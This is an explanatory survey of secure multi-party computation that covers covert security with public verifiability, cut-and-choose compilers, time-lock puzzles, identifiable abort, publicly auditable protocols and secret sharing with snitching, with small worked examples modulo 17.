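Servers can also misbehave by sending wrong messages during a joint computation, as server 11 did in the example modulo 17. Covert security is a comparatively efficient way to catch such deviations some of the time, and public verifiability adds evidence that a judge can check.

### Between semi-honest and malicious servers

Cryptographers traditionally design MPC protocols for one of two kinds of dishonest party: semi-honest parties, who follow every instruction but study the messages they receive to learn more than they should, and malicious parties, who may do anything. Protocols for semi-honest parties are fast but guarantee nothing once somebody deviates, while protocols that withstand malicious parties need much more computation and communication.

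In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell introduced covert parties, which are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. They thought this described many businesses, political institutions and diplomats, for whom exposure would mean bad press and a damaged reputation.

A covertly secure protocol guarantees that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. With a factor of 0.9, a cheater goes undetected at most one time in ten. The protocol offers no protection against an undetected cheater, who may learn everyone's private data and choose the result.

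In Aumann and Lindell's definition, the chance of detection must be at least the deterrence factor times the chance that a party cheats successfully. They rejected a simpler definition covering only parties whose messages look exactly like honest ones, because it would leave out a party that accepts a one-in-a-million risk of exposure. They also decided against requiring the protocol to catch every dishonest party with probability 0.5, which is impossible because a party might cheat in only 1% of runs and behave honestly in the rest.

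The definition has three versions of increasing strength. The weakest lets a party decide whether to cheat based on the other parties' inputs. The middle version rules this out, but a cheater may still learn the inputs even when caught. Under the strongest version, a cheater who is caught learns nothing. A protocol that meets the strongest version with a deterrence factor of 1 is as secure as one designed for malicious parties.

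In all three versions, the protocol must not accuse a party that followed the rules. However, the basic definition may treat a party that stops halfway as a cheater, even if it only crashed. Aumann and Lindell argue that a party can save its state to disk and resume after a crash, so a crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical moment would be highly suspicious. They also give a stricter definition under which honest parties never accuse a party merely for stopping.

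### Running several copies and opening all but one

Covertly secure protocols usually rely on a technique called cut-and-choose, which works as follows.

1. Each server draws a random seed for each of k copies of a semi-honest protocol and commits to it.
2. The servers run all k copies and derive every random choice from the seeds. A server's seed and the messages it receives then completely determine what it should send.
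3. The servers pick one copy at random to keep closed and reveal their seeds for all the others.
4. Everyone re-runs the opened copies and compares the messages. If they all match, the servers use the result of the closed copy.

To corrupt the result undetected, a cheater must deviate in the copy that stays closed and behave correctly in all the others. It can only guess which of the k copies that will be, so it escapes with probability 1/k and the deterrence factor is 1 − 1/k. The factor is 0.5 with two copies and 0.9 with ten.

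The work grows in proportion to the number of copies, k, but a cheater's chance of escaping detection falls only as 1/k. Reducing that chance to one in a million would take a million copies, so protocols that identify cheaters with near certainty use other techniques.

Opening a copy reveals everything in it, so the copies must not contain private data. This still leaves a lot to check, because many MPC protocols do most of their work before the inputs arrive. A typical product of this preparation is a multiplication triple, which consists of random numbers a and b and their product c, each split into shares. For example, servers 3 and 5 might hold these additive shares modulo 17:

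| Number | Server 3's share | Server 5's share | Sum modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| b | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| c | 15 | 4 | 2 |

To multiply two shared numbers x and y later, the servers openly compute x − a and y − b, which reveal nothing because a and b are random. They then use the identity

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

If x is 3 and y is 5, the two differences are 7 and 14, and the right-hand side is 2 + 56 + 182 + 98 = 338, which is 15 modulo 17. If a server tampers with the preparation so that c is 3 instead of 2, the product comes out as 16.

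The servers can prepare k batches of triples, open all but one and compute with the unopened one. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin proved in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (2020) that the whole computation has the same deterrence factor as the preparation if the later phase, which handles the inputs, is secure against malicious servers. If a server deviates in that later phase, the computation stops but produces no evidence against anyone.

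Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol uses garbled circuits. One party encrypts a circuit for the agreed function, and the other evaluates it without seeing the intermediate values. In the basic version, the first party sends two garbled circuits and the second opens one at random.

A cheater could still pass this check by building a circuit with two sets of keys, one that decrypts it to the agreed function and one that decrypts it to something else. The cheater would supply the good keys for the circuit the other party opens and the bad keys for the circuit the other party uses. Aumann and Lindell prevent this by making the first party commit to its keys when it sends the circuits.

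### From suspicion to evidence

If server 5 catches server 11 cheating, it can't convince a judge, because it could have invented the messages. In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi pointed out in *Calling out Cheaters* that this weakens the deterrent, especially when a powerful company deals with an individual citizen. They proposed covert security with public verifiability, in which an honest party that detects cheating also obtains a cheating certificate that others can verify.

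The honest party computes the certificate from what it saw during the protocol. A judge can check it without contacting any of the parties, and either learns the cheater's name or rejects the certificate. Asharov and Orlandi require accountability and defamation-freeness. Accountability means that the judge accepts the certificate whenever an honest party has detected cheating. Defamation-freeness, the counterpart of non-imputability in traceable secret sharing, means that nobody can produce a valid certificate against an honest party. As in the 2021 tracing scheme, the judge needs a public register of signature keys.

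Public exposure can also reduce the number of copies needed. Suppose a server gains 10 from successful cheating, gains 0 from honesty and loses 2 if only its partner finds out that it cheated. Honesty is the better choice if the deterrence factor exceeds (10 − 0)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83, which requires seven copies. If a public certificate increases the loss to 30, the threshold falls to 10/40, or 0.25, and two copies are enough.

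A certificate of cheating must not expose the accuser's private data or let the accuser frame an innocent server, and signing every message does not by itself prevent either. Suppose server 5 sends its input encrypted under its own key, and server 11 later sends an incorrect message encrypted under the same key. To prove the cheating, server 5 would have to publish the key, and server 11 could then decrypt the input. A dishonest accuser might also construct a different key under which an innocent message decrypts to an illegal one.

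Signatures also don't stop a cheater from quitting the protocol before the others can prove it cheated. Suppose server 11 deviated in copy 4 of ten, and a joint coin toss decides that copy 7 will stay closed. Server 11 knows that the others will re-run copy 4, so it stops responding before revealing its seed. The others will suspect it, but they have no certificate, and server 11 can blame its network connection. The protocol therefore has to make a cheater hand over the evidence before it knows which copies the others will check.

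### Signed oblivious transfer

Asharov and Orlandi's two-party solution builds on oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver chooses one of several messages held by a sender. The receiver learns only the chosen message, and the sender doesn't learn which one it was.

In their protocol, the sender builds the garbled circuits. With ten circuits, it enters ten packages; package 7, for example, contains the keys to every circuit except circuit 7. The receiver secretly chooses a package, opens nine circuits and evaluates the remaining one. The sender can still quit, but its decision can't depend on the receiver's choice.

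The receiver also needs a signature on the package, and the signature must include the package's number. Otherwise, a sender that corrupted circuit 4 could put the harmless package 4, which leaves that circuit closed, in all ten places. A receiver who asked for package 7 could not then prove that it had not asked for package 4. The receiver must also know that the signatures on all the packages are valid, or the sender could leave the incriminating packages unsigned. Asharov and Orlandi call a protocol with these guarantees signed oblivious transfer. A later version of *Calling out Cheaters* corrects a technical problem in this part of the paper.

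The sender can also cheat to learn one bit of the receiver's input. The receiver obtains the keys for its input bits by oblivious transfer, and the sender can supply a useless key for the value 1 of some bit. The receiver then complains only if the bit is 1, so its reaction reveals the bit. To prevent this, the receiver splits each input bit into m random bits that add up to it modulo 2. To learn the real bit, the sender has to interfere with all m bits, and the receiver notices with probability 1 − 2^(−m+1).

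The deterrence factor for k circuits is (1 − 1/k)(1 − 2^(−m+1)). With three circuits and m = 3, this is 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.5. Asharov and Orlandi put the slowdown relative to a semi-honest protocol at roughly the inverse of the deterrence factor, but this can't be right for high factors. By that estimate, a factor of 0.9 would make the protocol only 1.1 times slower, even though it requires more than ten circuits.

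Kolesnikov and Malozemoff (2015), in *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*, made the transfers more efficient. According to Damgård and colleagues, they did so by producing many signed transfers from a few computationally intensive public-key operations.

### Seeds and signed transcripts

In 2019, Hong and others showed that ordinary oblivious transfer is enough if the parties derive their random choices from seeds. Damgård and colleagues used the same idea to build a compiler that converts any semi-honest two-party protocol without private inputs into one that is covertly secure and publicly verifiable.

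Suppose servers 3 and 5 run the compiler. Each server enters its seeds for all k copies into an oblivious transfer and obtains the other's seeds for the copies it wants to check, without revealing which ones. They then run the copies and sign a record of everything, including the transfers. Each server checks its chosen copies only after receiving the other's signature. If it finds a deviation, it already has the evidence it needs for a certificate.

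Suppose server 3 accuses server 5 of deviating in copy 4. The certificate contains server 5's signature, the record, and the seed that server 3 used as receiver in the transfer. The judge first checks the signature. It then repeats server 3's side of the transfer to recover server 5's seed for copy 4, and computes from that seed what server 5 should have sent. If the record contains a different message, the judge convicts server 5.

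The judge doesn't have to check whether server 3 behaved correctly in copy 4. The protocol prescribes a response to every incoming message, so a bad message from server 3 can't force an honest server 5 to deviate.

However, the judge must recover the right seed. If the oblivious transfer had even a tiny chance of delivering the wrong message, a dishonest accuser could search for random choices that produce a false seed and use it to frame its partner. Damgård and colleagues therefore require a transfer that never errs. They note that Hong and colleagues don't mention this requirement or formally prove that their protocol prevents framing.

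Both servers choose copies to check, so each must check fewer than half to guarantee that at least one stays closed. This keeps the deterrence factor below 1/2. If each server checks two of three copies, the factor rises to 2/3, but the servers leave the same copy closed only one time in three. Otherwise they have to start over, so they need three runs on average, or nine copies.

The compiler is still useful for preparing multiplication triples. For SPDZ, a family of MPC protocols, Damgård and colleagues state that a deterrence factor of 1/3 makes the preparation roughly three times faster than the best known method for malicious parties. Preparation dominates SPDZ's running time, so the whole computation speeds up by about the same factor. Public verifiability adds almost no overhead to earlier covertly secure versions.

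Their second compiler handles computations with private inputs. Each of the two real servers simulates, say, ten virtual servers and splits its input into ten additive shares, one for each. The 20 virtual servers run a semi-honest protocol that combines the shares and computes the function. Each real server secretly checks five of the other's virtual servers, whose seeds and input shares it receives in advance.

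The checks don't reveal the other server's input, because recovering it takes all ten shares. But any deviation must occur in at least one virtual server, which the other side checks with probability 5/10, so the deterrence factor is 0.5. The servers sign their messages as they send them, so a cheater can't withhold the evidence afterwards. The virtual servers also keep the result in shared form until the end. If they computed it openly bit by bit, a server could look at the first few bits and then decide whether cheating was worth the risk.

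The underlying protocol has to be much stronger than an ordinary two-party protocol. It must keep the inputs secret even though a real server has access to the data of 15 of the 20 virtual servers (the ten it simulates and the five it checks).

### Time-lock puzzles for more than two servers

Letting each server secretly choose which copies to check works badly for larger groups. If five servers each check all but one of six copies, a copy stays closed only if all five leave out the same one. This happens once in 6⁴ = 1,296 runs on average. Each server could instead check only one copy, but the deterrence factor would then be 1/6.

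Faust, Hazay and colleagues, in *Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation*, solved this in 2021 by having all the servers check the same copies. Their comparison shows how much this helps:

| Servers | Copies | Factor with one shared choice | Factor with separate choices, no repeats | Expected runs for separate choices to match the shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
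| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 4/10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 9/10 | 3/10 | 100 |
| 5 | 6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1,296 |

Repeated runs also make sabotage easier, because dishonest servers can coordinate their choices. If all but one of the servers are dishonest and together they check every copy, no run succeeds.

With a shared choice, the servers again have to prevent the cheater from quitting. Faust and colleagues put the choice in a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can open after a certain amount of computing time. The standard puzzle, by Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, requires many successive squarings modulo N, the product of two large primes. As a small example, with N = 187 and a starting value of 3, nine squarings give 9, 81, 16, 69, 86, 103, 137, 69 and 86. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't speed up the work.

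Nine squarings raise 3 to the power 512, but someone who knows that 187 = 11 × 17 can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by 10 × 16 = 160. The remainder is 32, so they need only five squarings. The saving is far greater in a real puzzle, which has a long series of squarings.

The compiler works in five steps.

1. For every copy, each server commits to a private random string. The servers then toss coins to generate a public string for each server. A server's seed is the sum of its two strings, so no server can choose its seed.
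2. The servers run all the copies. Every message goes to every server, which gives them identical transcripts if everyone is honest.
3. In a small secure computation that withstands malicious servers, the servers randomly select the copy that will stay closed. The computation locks this choice in a puzzle, together with the private strings for all the other copies.
4. For each copy, every server signs the transcript, the commitments, the public strings and the puzzle. If a signature is missing, the honest servers stop.
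5. The secure computation reveals the contents of the puzzle. If somebody quits at this stage, the others solve the puzzle and get the same information.

When server 11 signs, it doesn't know which copies the others will check, and once it has signed, it can no longer withhold the evidence. Solving the puzzle only has to take longer than two rounds of communication, so it can still be quick. If all the servers are honest, nobody has to solve it.

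Anyone who knows the prime factors of N could open the puzzle immediately and quit before signing. Either a trusted party must therefore generate N and delete the factors, or the servers must generate N jointly in a one-time ceremony, as the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash did for a similar purpose. The protocol also depends on messages arriving on time, because a server that delays a round for long enough can solve the puzzle before it signs.

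Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi also specified a general compiler for more than two parties. When most of the servers are honest, secret sharing that anyone can verify can replace the puzzles. Attema, Dunning and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability for Honest Majority MPC* and claim it is orders of magnitude more efficient. If a cheater leaves, the honest servers can recover the information they need from their shares. With five servers, this works if at most two are dishonest.

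### What the judge receives and re-runs

Suppose five servers use Faust and colleagues' compiler with ten copies. Server 11 deviates in copy 4, and copy 7 stays closed. Server 5 re-runs copy 4, notices the deviation, and sends server 11's signed record of that copy to the judge, along with the openings of all five servers' commitments.

The judge checks the signature, opens the commitments and adds the public strings to get the five seeds. It then re-runs copy 4 from the beginning and looks for the first message that differs from the transcript. If server 11 sent that message, the judge convicts it. Only the first difference matters, because a wrong message makes honest servers' later messages differ from the re-run too.

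A server can also cheat by entering an opening in step 3 that doesn't match its commitment, so that nobody can recover its seed. The certificate then contains the puzzle's solution and a short proof that it is correct, which the judge can verify quickly without repeating the squarings.

To frame an honest server, an accuser would have to forge its signature, open a commitment in two different ways or prove a false solution to the puzzle.

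Each certificate names only one server, even if several cheated together. A coalition could therefore have its most expendable member send the first wrong message. If the servers belong to separate companies, this member would presumably want compensation for the risk. If one company secretly owns them, it could give this role to a small subsidiary.

### Costs, certificate sizes and deposits

In Faust and colleagues' compiler, running ten copies of the semi-honest protocol takes ten times as much computation as running one. Sending every message to every server can increase communication by another factor of n − 1, so five servers running ten copies may send 40 times as much data as in the original protocol. The semi-honest protocol still takes the same number of rounds because the copies run in parallel.

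Creating the puzzle also takes a lot of computation. According to Faust and colleagues' formula, a simple design needs about 1.65 trillion AND gates when N is 2,048 bits long, almost all of them for two exponentiations. They sketch an improvement that moves the exponentiations out of the secure computation. The number of gates then grows with the square of N's length instead of the cube, which could reduce it by a factor of around a thousand. The computation needed for the puzzle doesn't depend on the size of the copies, so it matters less when the servers prepare large batches of triples.

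For five servers and ten copies, the certificate takes up a few kilobytes plus the complete transcript of one copy, which can be very large if the copy produced millions of triples. A certificate from Damgård and colleagues' first compiler contains the transcripts of all the copies. A court could appoint an expert to re-run the computation, but checking such a large certificate in a smart contract would be difficult because blockchain storage and computation are expensive.

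Faust and colleagues mention smart contracts as a way to punish cheaters. Before the computation begins, each server would pay into the contract a deposit larger than what it might gain by cheating. If somebody submits a valid certificate, the contract takes the convicted server's deposit and can use it to compensate the others.

Financially backed covert security, introduced in 2022, makes such a contract cheaper to run because the contract only has to check a single disputed message instead of re-running the whole protocol. In an interactive version, the accuser and the accused narrow their dispute to a single step, such as one gate of a circuit. If they halve the disputed part in each round, they can find the disputed step in a million-step computation in about 20 rounds.

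A server that quits before signing doesn't lose a deposit secured in this way, because there is no certificate against it. Faust and colleagues' compiler doesn't even identify the server that stopped the computation. A malicious server could therefore keep a service from running without losing its deposit.

Low deterrence factors work best when a cheater gains little from each successful deviation and has to deviate repeatedly. With a factor of 0.5, a server that cheats in ten separate runs has only a one in 1,024 chance of escaping detection every time. But if a single success reveals the entire secret, the server may accept a 50% chance of detection. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) try to reduce this danger in *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* by limiting what an undetected cheater can learn and guaranteeing a correct result even when cheating goes undetected.

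### Servers that follow the protocol

Servers that follow the protocol but exchange their shares outside it produce no certificate. The judge's re-run will match the transcript exactly, and adding more copies does not help because none of them contains a deviation.

This follows from the definition of covert security. As Aumann and Lindell note, honest parties never accuse anyone when the corrupted parties are semi-honest, and pooling shares outside the protocol is semi-honest behaviour. Once t servers have recovered the secret this way, every message they signed is evidence that they followed the protocol.

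## Identifiable abort and publicly auditable computation

A covertly secure protocol with ten copies lets a cheater escape detection one time in ten. Protocols designed for malicious servers reduce this chance to almost zero, but most of them show only that somebody cheated. A server can therefore send a wrong value, halt the computation and deny responsibility. Protocols with identifiable abort also identify the cheater, and publicly auditable protocols let outsiders check the computation.

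### Why a failed check doesn't identify the culprit

SPDZ splits each value into additive shares and attaches an authentication tag, which is the value multiplied by a secret key. The servers hold only shares of the key and the tag. Suppose servers 3, 5 and 11 hold the value 6 modulo 17. The key is 5, so the tag is 30, or 13:

| Server | Share of the value | Share of the key | Share of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
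| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 11 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum modulo 17 | 6 | 5 | 13 |

The servers open the value by publishing their shares, but server 11 sends 10 instead of 9, which makes the sum 7. To check this sum, each server multiplies its share of the key by 7 and subtracts the product from its share of the tag. The results are 10, 3 and 16, which add up to 12. They would add up to 0 if the value were correct, so the servers know that 7 is wrong. Server 11 could hide the error by adding 5 to its result, but only if it guessed the key, which practically never happens with numbers of realistic size.

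If server 3 or server 5 had added 1 to its share instead, the three results would have been the same. A server might also have sent a correct share and then lied about its result, so the honest servers have to stop without knowing which server cheated.

This makes sabotage risk-free, as Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas pointed out in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (2014). A single malicious server can force an abort without being accused, and it may learn the result while the others get nothing. *TAPAS* (2026), which describes a protocol for two servers that add up clients' private data, notes that in earlier protocols of this kind, a malicious server could keep an honest client's data out of the total by falsely reporting an error.

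### Identifiable abort

No protocol can guarantee a result when most of the servers may be dishonest. Ishai and colleagues therefore use a definition that lets dishonest servers stop the computation, but only if all the honest servers then agree on the identity of one dishonest server. The honest servers can exclude that server and start again.

The construction converts a semi-honest protocol into one with identifiable abort. Before the computation, each server receives random data and commits to that data and its own input. Whenever the original protocol requires a server to send a message, the server broadcasts it with a zero-knowledge proof that the message follows from the committed data. The proof reveals nothing else. If a proof fails, everyone can see which server sent it.

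A server commits to a message m by broadcasting m ⊕ r, where r is a random string that came with a signature. It later opens the commitment by revealing r and the signature. The scheme is secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power because each server checks the signature with its own private key. But an outside judge has no such key, so only the participants can verify the evidence.

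Publicly identifiable abort removes this restriction. Clients, courts and smart contracts can verify who caused the failure, and in the strongest version they can do so even if every server is dishonest.

Restarting without the culprit can do harm. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an auction, where a dishonest bidder could learn from the aborted round how the others bid and adapt. A coalition can also give up its members one at a time, forcing a new run for each.

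### When two servers disagree about a message

Suppose server 5 complains that server 11 never sent its share, and server 11 insists that it did. Either server 11 kept silent or server 5 is lying, and a judge sees the same two claims in both cases. Signatures don't resolve the dispute, because they prove what a server wrote but not when it was sent. Server 5 cannot prove that nothing arrived, and if server 11 produces a correctly signed message in court, it may have written that message after the complaint.

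When most of the servers are honest, they don't need a verdict on every dispute. In *SLIDE* (2026), a protocol for shuffling Shamir shares, every failed check exposes either a dishonest server or a pair of servers in dispute, at least one of them dishonest. If at most two of five servers are dishonest, a server in dispute with three others must be dishonest, because an honest server can only have disputes with dishonest ones. However, a single dispute can't justify taking either server's deposit, and if there are only two servers, there is never any more evidence to collect.

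To convince an outsider, the servers need a shared record. This is usually a bulletin board, a public log that everyone can read and nobody can alter, such as a blockchain. Server 11 must post its share there before a deadline. If it doesn't, it is at fault, whatever server 5 says. Confidential messages can be posted in encrypted form. A server whose connection fails just before the deadline looks the same as one that withholds its share on purpose, so a contract would have to allow some delay. Rivinius and colleagues send all communication through a bulletin board and think that any protocol with public verification probably needs one.

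### Computing on commitments

*Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head* (Baum and Zok, 2026) traces publicly auditable MPC to a 2014 paper by Baum, Damgård and Orlandi. An auditor who took no part in the computation can check that the output is correct even if every server is corrupt. The servers publish a commitment to each of their shares, and the auditor repeats the computation on the commitments.

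This works because the commitments are homomorphic, meaning anyone can combine the commitments to two numbers into a commitment to their sum or difference. In a small example, a server commits to a share s by drawing a random number r and publishing 64^s × 9^r modulo 103. Server 11's share of the secret 6 is 13, and with r = 4 its commitment is 13. Its share of a random number b is 5, and with r = 2 the commitment to that share is 14.

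To multiply with a triple, the servers have to open the difference between the secret and b. Server 11's share of this difference is 13 − 5 = 8, and its random number is 4 − 2 = 2. Everyone else can compute the matching commitment by dividing 13 by 14 modulo 103, which gives 23. When server 11 posts the pair (8, 2), they compute 64⁸ × 9² = 23 and accept it. If it posts (7, 2), they get 76, and anyone who reads the board can see that server 11 lied. (In such a small example, server 11 could find another pair that fits, such as (7, 8). With realistic numbers it can't, provided it doesn't know which power of 64 equals 9.)

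Rivinius and colleagues turn this idea into a complete protocol that uses lattice-based commitments and replaces SPDZ's additive shares with Shamir shares.

1. In the offline phase, before the inputs arrive, the servers jointly create random values and multiplication triples. Each server receives its own shares and everyone's commitments, and posts proofs that it carried out the critical steps correctly.
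2. Clients post their inputs in encrypted form. The servers open each input minus a random value, and add this difference to their shares of the random value to get shares of the input.
3. For additions, every server computes on its own shares and on everyone's commitments.
4. For multiplications, the servers open two masked values as in the example. They ignore any share that doesn't match its commitment and continue if at least t valid shares remain.
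5. To open the result, each server makes a fresh commitment to its final share, proves that the old and new commitments contain the same number, and opens the new one.
6. The judge repeats all the public calculations and lists every server that posted an invalid opening or proof.

The fresh commitments in step 5 allow the security proof to work with smaller commitments. In initial tests, a version without the fresh commitments was about four times slower online.

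With five servers and a threshold of 4, one malicious server can't stop the computation, and three together can't read the inputs. A threshold of 3 protects against two malicious servers but lets three colluding servers read the inputs. If the computation does fail, the judge can name at least n − t + 1 culprits, because at least that many servers must misbehave to leave fewer than t valid shares. Rivinius and colleagues call this public accountability. According to their comparison, the 2014 protocol lets anyone verify the output but doesn't identify who spoiled it.

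The guarantee holds even when every server is corrupt, but only because the servers don't choose the parameters of the commitment scheme. If they did, they might build in a way to open a commitment to two different numbers. The audit also doesn't establish that the inputs are the right ones. If a company promises to run one model but enters the weights of a cheaper one, a correct computation with those weights will pass the audit unless the customer has an independent commitment to the right weights.

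### Measured costs

Rivinius and colleagues tested their protocol on Network A, a small neural network that needs about 118,000 multiplications. Three servers with a threshold of 2 processed 32,768 inputs at once. The online phase took 20 times as long as plain SPDZ's with no network delay and 11 times as long with a delay of 100 milliseconds. They extrapolated the offline running times from tests of single operations. The commitments were large enough for ResNet152, a much bigger image-recognition network, but the timings cover only Network A.

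*Catching MPC Cheaters* (Cunningham, Fuller and Yakoubov, 2017) took a more optimistic approach, in which the servers check commitments only after something has gone wrong. Rivinius and colleagues found this faster than their own protocol when everyone was honest, but slower when the servers had to identify a cheater.

*Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2022 design so that the computation can continue even when most of the servers are malicious. A third party keeps a decryption key for each server's encrypted shares. When a server cheats, the third party publishes that server's key, and the other servers decrypt its shares and continue. On Network A, recovery took 0.096 seconds per input. This design creates a new opportunity for collusion, because the third party holds all the keys and needs only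 one server's copy of the encrypted shares to read everything.

| Measurement, per input | SPDZ or a similar protocol | Protocol that identifies cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, data per server, online (Rivinius and colleagues) | 3.61 MiB | 17.48 MiB |
| Network A, data per server, offline (Rivinius and colleagues) | 897 MiB | 2.58 GiB |
| Network A, online running time (Wang and colleagues) | 0.0036 s | 0.227 s |
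| Tumour classification, running time (Wang and colleagues) | about 0.005 s | 0.077 s |
| Iris classification, running time (Wang and colleagues) | about 0.003 s | 0.014 s |

The two classification tasks are among the few published examples of machine-learning inference with this kind of protection. Both use logistic regression. The servers compute only a weighted sum of the features (30 for a tumour, four for an iris), and the client converts the sum into a probability. Accuracy was the same as without MPC. Wang and colleagues report that their protocol was about 20 times faster than the alternatives when the servers were in different regions of the United States, but they compared their average time per input in a large batch with single runs of the other protocols.

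### Cheaper checks

Commitments take a lot of computation to create and verify, while authentication tags take only a multiplication and an addition. Rivinius (2025), in *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption*, therefore puts a tag on each server's individual share instead of on the whole value. For example, with a key of 5 and a random mask of 9, server 11's share of 13 gets the tag 5 × 13 + 9 = 74, or 6 modulo 17. If the server claims a share of 12, it needs the tag 1, which it can't work out without the key. The servers publish the key and the masks after the computation, so anyone can check every tag. The result stays masked until this check succeeds, and a second key protects the final opening.

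Checking a tag took about 21 nanoseconds on a laptop. Rivinius's charts show factors of 4.21 on a local network and 2.35 over long distances for multiplication relative to SPDZ, which appear to be slowdowns. The protocol was up to 18% faster than SPDZ online and more than twice as efficient offline when adding up clients' data, because clients do less work when they can verify the servers publicly. The International Association for Cryptologic Research awarded the software a badge for reproduced results. However, the servers jointly hold the key, so they could presumably forge tags if they all colluded, whereas they cannot forge commitments.

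Baum and Zok keep the guarantee that holds even when every server is corrupt. They replace the public-key commitments with ones that need only a hash function, and SPDZ's lattice-based preparation with a more flexible method. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) focus on communication in *Multi-Committee MPC*. They claim the first protocol with identifiable abort whose communication complexity is constant when most servers are dishonest but more than one is honest.

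### Compared with covert security

A server that deviates from one of these protocols is caught except with negligible probability, so it can't gamble on getting away with one valuable deviation, as it can under covert security. Quitting is also riskier with a bulletin board, because a missing post counts against the server that should have made it.

Catching cheaters with certainty adds overhead. Damgård and colleagues' covert compiler speeds up the preparation of triples for SPDZ, but the 2022 protocol of Rivinius and colleagues sends about three times as much data as SPDZ in this phase.

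The evidence can also be far larger. For Network A, the three servers together post nearly 8 GiB per input, so the record of a full batch would exceed 250 terabytes. A complete audit has to cover all of it. To convict one server of one false opening, a judge should need only the opening, the commitments it depends on and the masked values from the preceding multiplications. Covert certificates can be large too, but nobody has to store anything if no one cheats.

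A permanent public record also creates a privacy risk. The inputs and commitments on the board in the 2022 protocol are safe only as long as nobody can break the underlying cryptography, and an attacker who breaks it in twenty years could read today's inputs. Rivinius and colleagues expect the cryptography to withstand quantum computers but leave the detailed analysis to future work.

None of these protocols detects silent pooling either, because a successful audit shows that the output was correct, not that the shares stayed private. In Rivinius and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker receives all the inputs once t servers are corrupt, and the audit still succeeds.

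## Secret pooling of enough shares, and rewards for informers

If the operators of servers 3, 5 and 11 reconstruct the secret in private, neither an audit nor tracing can catch them, and they are the only witnesses. Cryptographers have therefore tried to get them to inform on one another by ensuring that at least one of them ends up with evidence and paying for it.

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) explains why signing the shares fails as a way to create evidence. The idea is that the dealer signs every share, so if server 3 sends its signed share to server 5, server 5 can show it to a judge. But signed shares have the same weaknesses as ordinary ones, since server 3 can leave out the signature and the dealer can frame server 3. The colluders can also avoid exchanging shares by running an MPC protocol that takes their shares as inputs and outputs only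 the secret, so none of them sees anything that incriminates another.

### A task for a single machine

Dziembowski and colleagues' solution assumes that some tasks are easy for one computer but infeasible for several parties who distrust one another and therefore have to use MPC. They call the field that studies such tasks individual cryptography. Their example is computing an enormous number of hashes. Common hash functions have no algebraic structure that an MPC protocol could exploit, so the parties can jointly compute a few hashes but can't compute trillions quickly.

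If reconstruction requires trillions of hashes, the colluders have to let one machine compute them. The machine's operator then learns something that only a reconstruction could have revealed, and that information is the snitching proof.

In a small example with two servers, both of which are needed, server 3 draws the random string 1011 and server 5 draws 0110. Their sum, position by position modulo 2, is 1101. The dealer draws a shorter string, 10. The three use MPC to compute the hash of the sum followed by the dealer's string, 110110, so each learns the hash but not the others' strings. To find the dealer's string later, server 5 sends 0110 to server 3, which adds it to its own string to get 1101. Server 3 then hashes 110100, 110101 and 110110, the last of which matches. It could not have learned the sum without server 5's help.

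The full scheme for n servers, all of which are needed, repeats this 128 times with longer strings.

1. In each round, every server draws a 128-bit string and the dealer draws a string of d bits. They use MPC to hash the sum of the servers' strings followed by the dealer's string.
2. Everyone sends the 128 hashes to the judge, who stops the sharing if the lists differ.
3. The dealer hashes the first bits of her 128 strings together, uses the result to encrypt the secret, and sends the ciphertext to the servers.
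4. To reconstruct the secret legally, the servers send their strings to one of them, called the chair. The chair computes the sums, searches for the dealer's 128 strings and decrypts the secret.

An informer needs only one of the sums. The dealer adds her own string from the same round. The judge then computes a single hash and checks whether it matches the published one. A match before the permitted date shows that every server gave up its string, so the judge can punish any of them. An honest server is safe even if the dealer and all the other servers conspire against it, because they can't compute a sum without its string.

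### How much hashing is enough

The colluders can still try to search inside an MPC protocol. The dealer must therefore estimate the number σ of hashes they could compute this way before the legal opening, and set d to log₂(σ/128) + 4, rounded up. For σ = 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, d is 37. The chair then needs about 8.8 trillion hashes, eight times σ, which takes 15 minutes on a machine that computes ten billion a second. Colluders who compute all σ hashes in MPC find about 16 of the 128 strings on average and have to guess the other 112 bits.

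The longer the dealer keeps the secret, the more time the colluders have. For the chair to finish in 15 minutes, hashing in MPC must be about 770 times slower than on the chair's machine if the secret is kept for a day, and about 280,000 times slower if it is kept for a year. Dziembowski and colleagues state only that MPC is orders of magnitude slower, and they leave open how well concrete hash functions fit the assumption.

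The evidence also becomes worthless once the servers have legally reconstructed the secret, because the chair then knows the sums. The scheme is therefore meant for secrets that the servers will open once, such as sealed bids, votes, embargoed documents and blockchain transactions whose order is not yet final.

Within these limits, the guarantee covers colluders who extract only part of the secret and those who reconstruct it only with some probability. For example, if colluders reconstruct the secret with probability 0.3 and otherwise behave honestly, a snitching proof exists with probability nearly 0.3 or higher.

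### Thresholds and coalitions that trust each other

For a threshold below n, the dealer encrypts the secret with a key and splits the key into Shamir shares. She splits each share into subshares and locks every subshare with the two-server version of the scheme. With five servers and a threshold of 3, server 3 has to open subshares with at least two other servers before it can recover its own share of the key.

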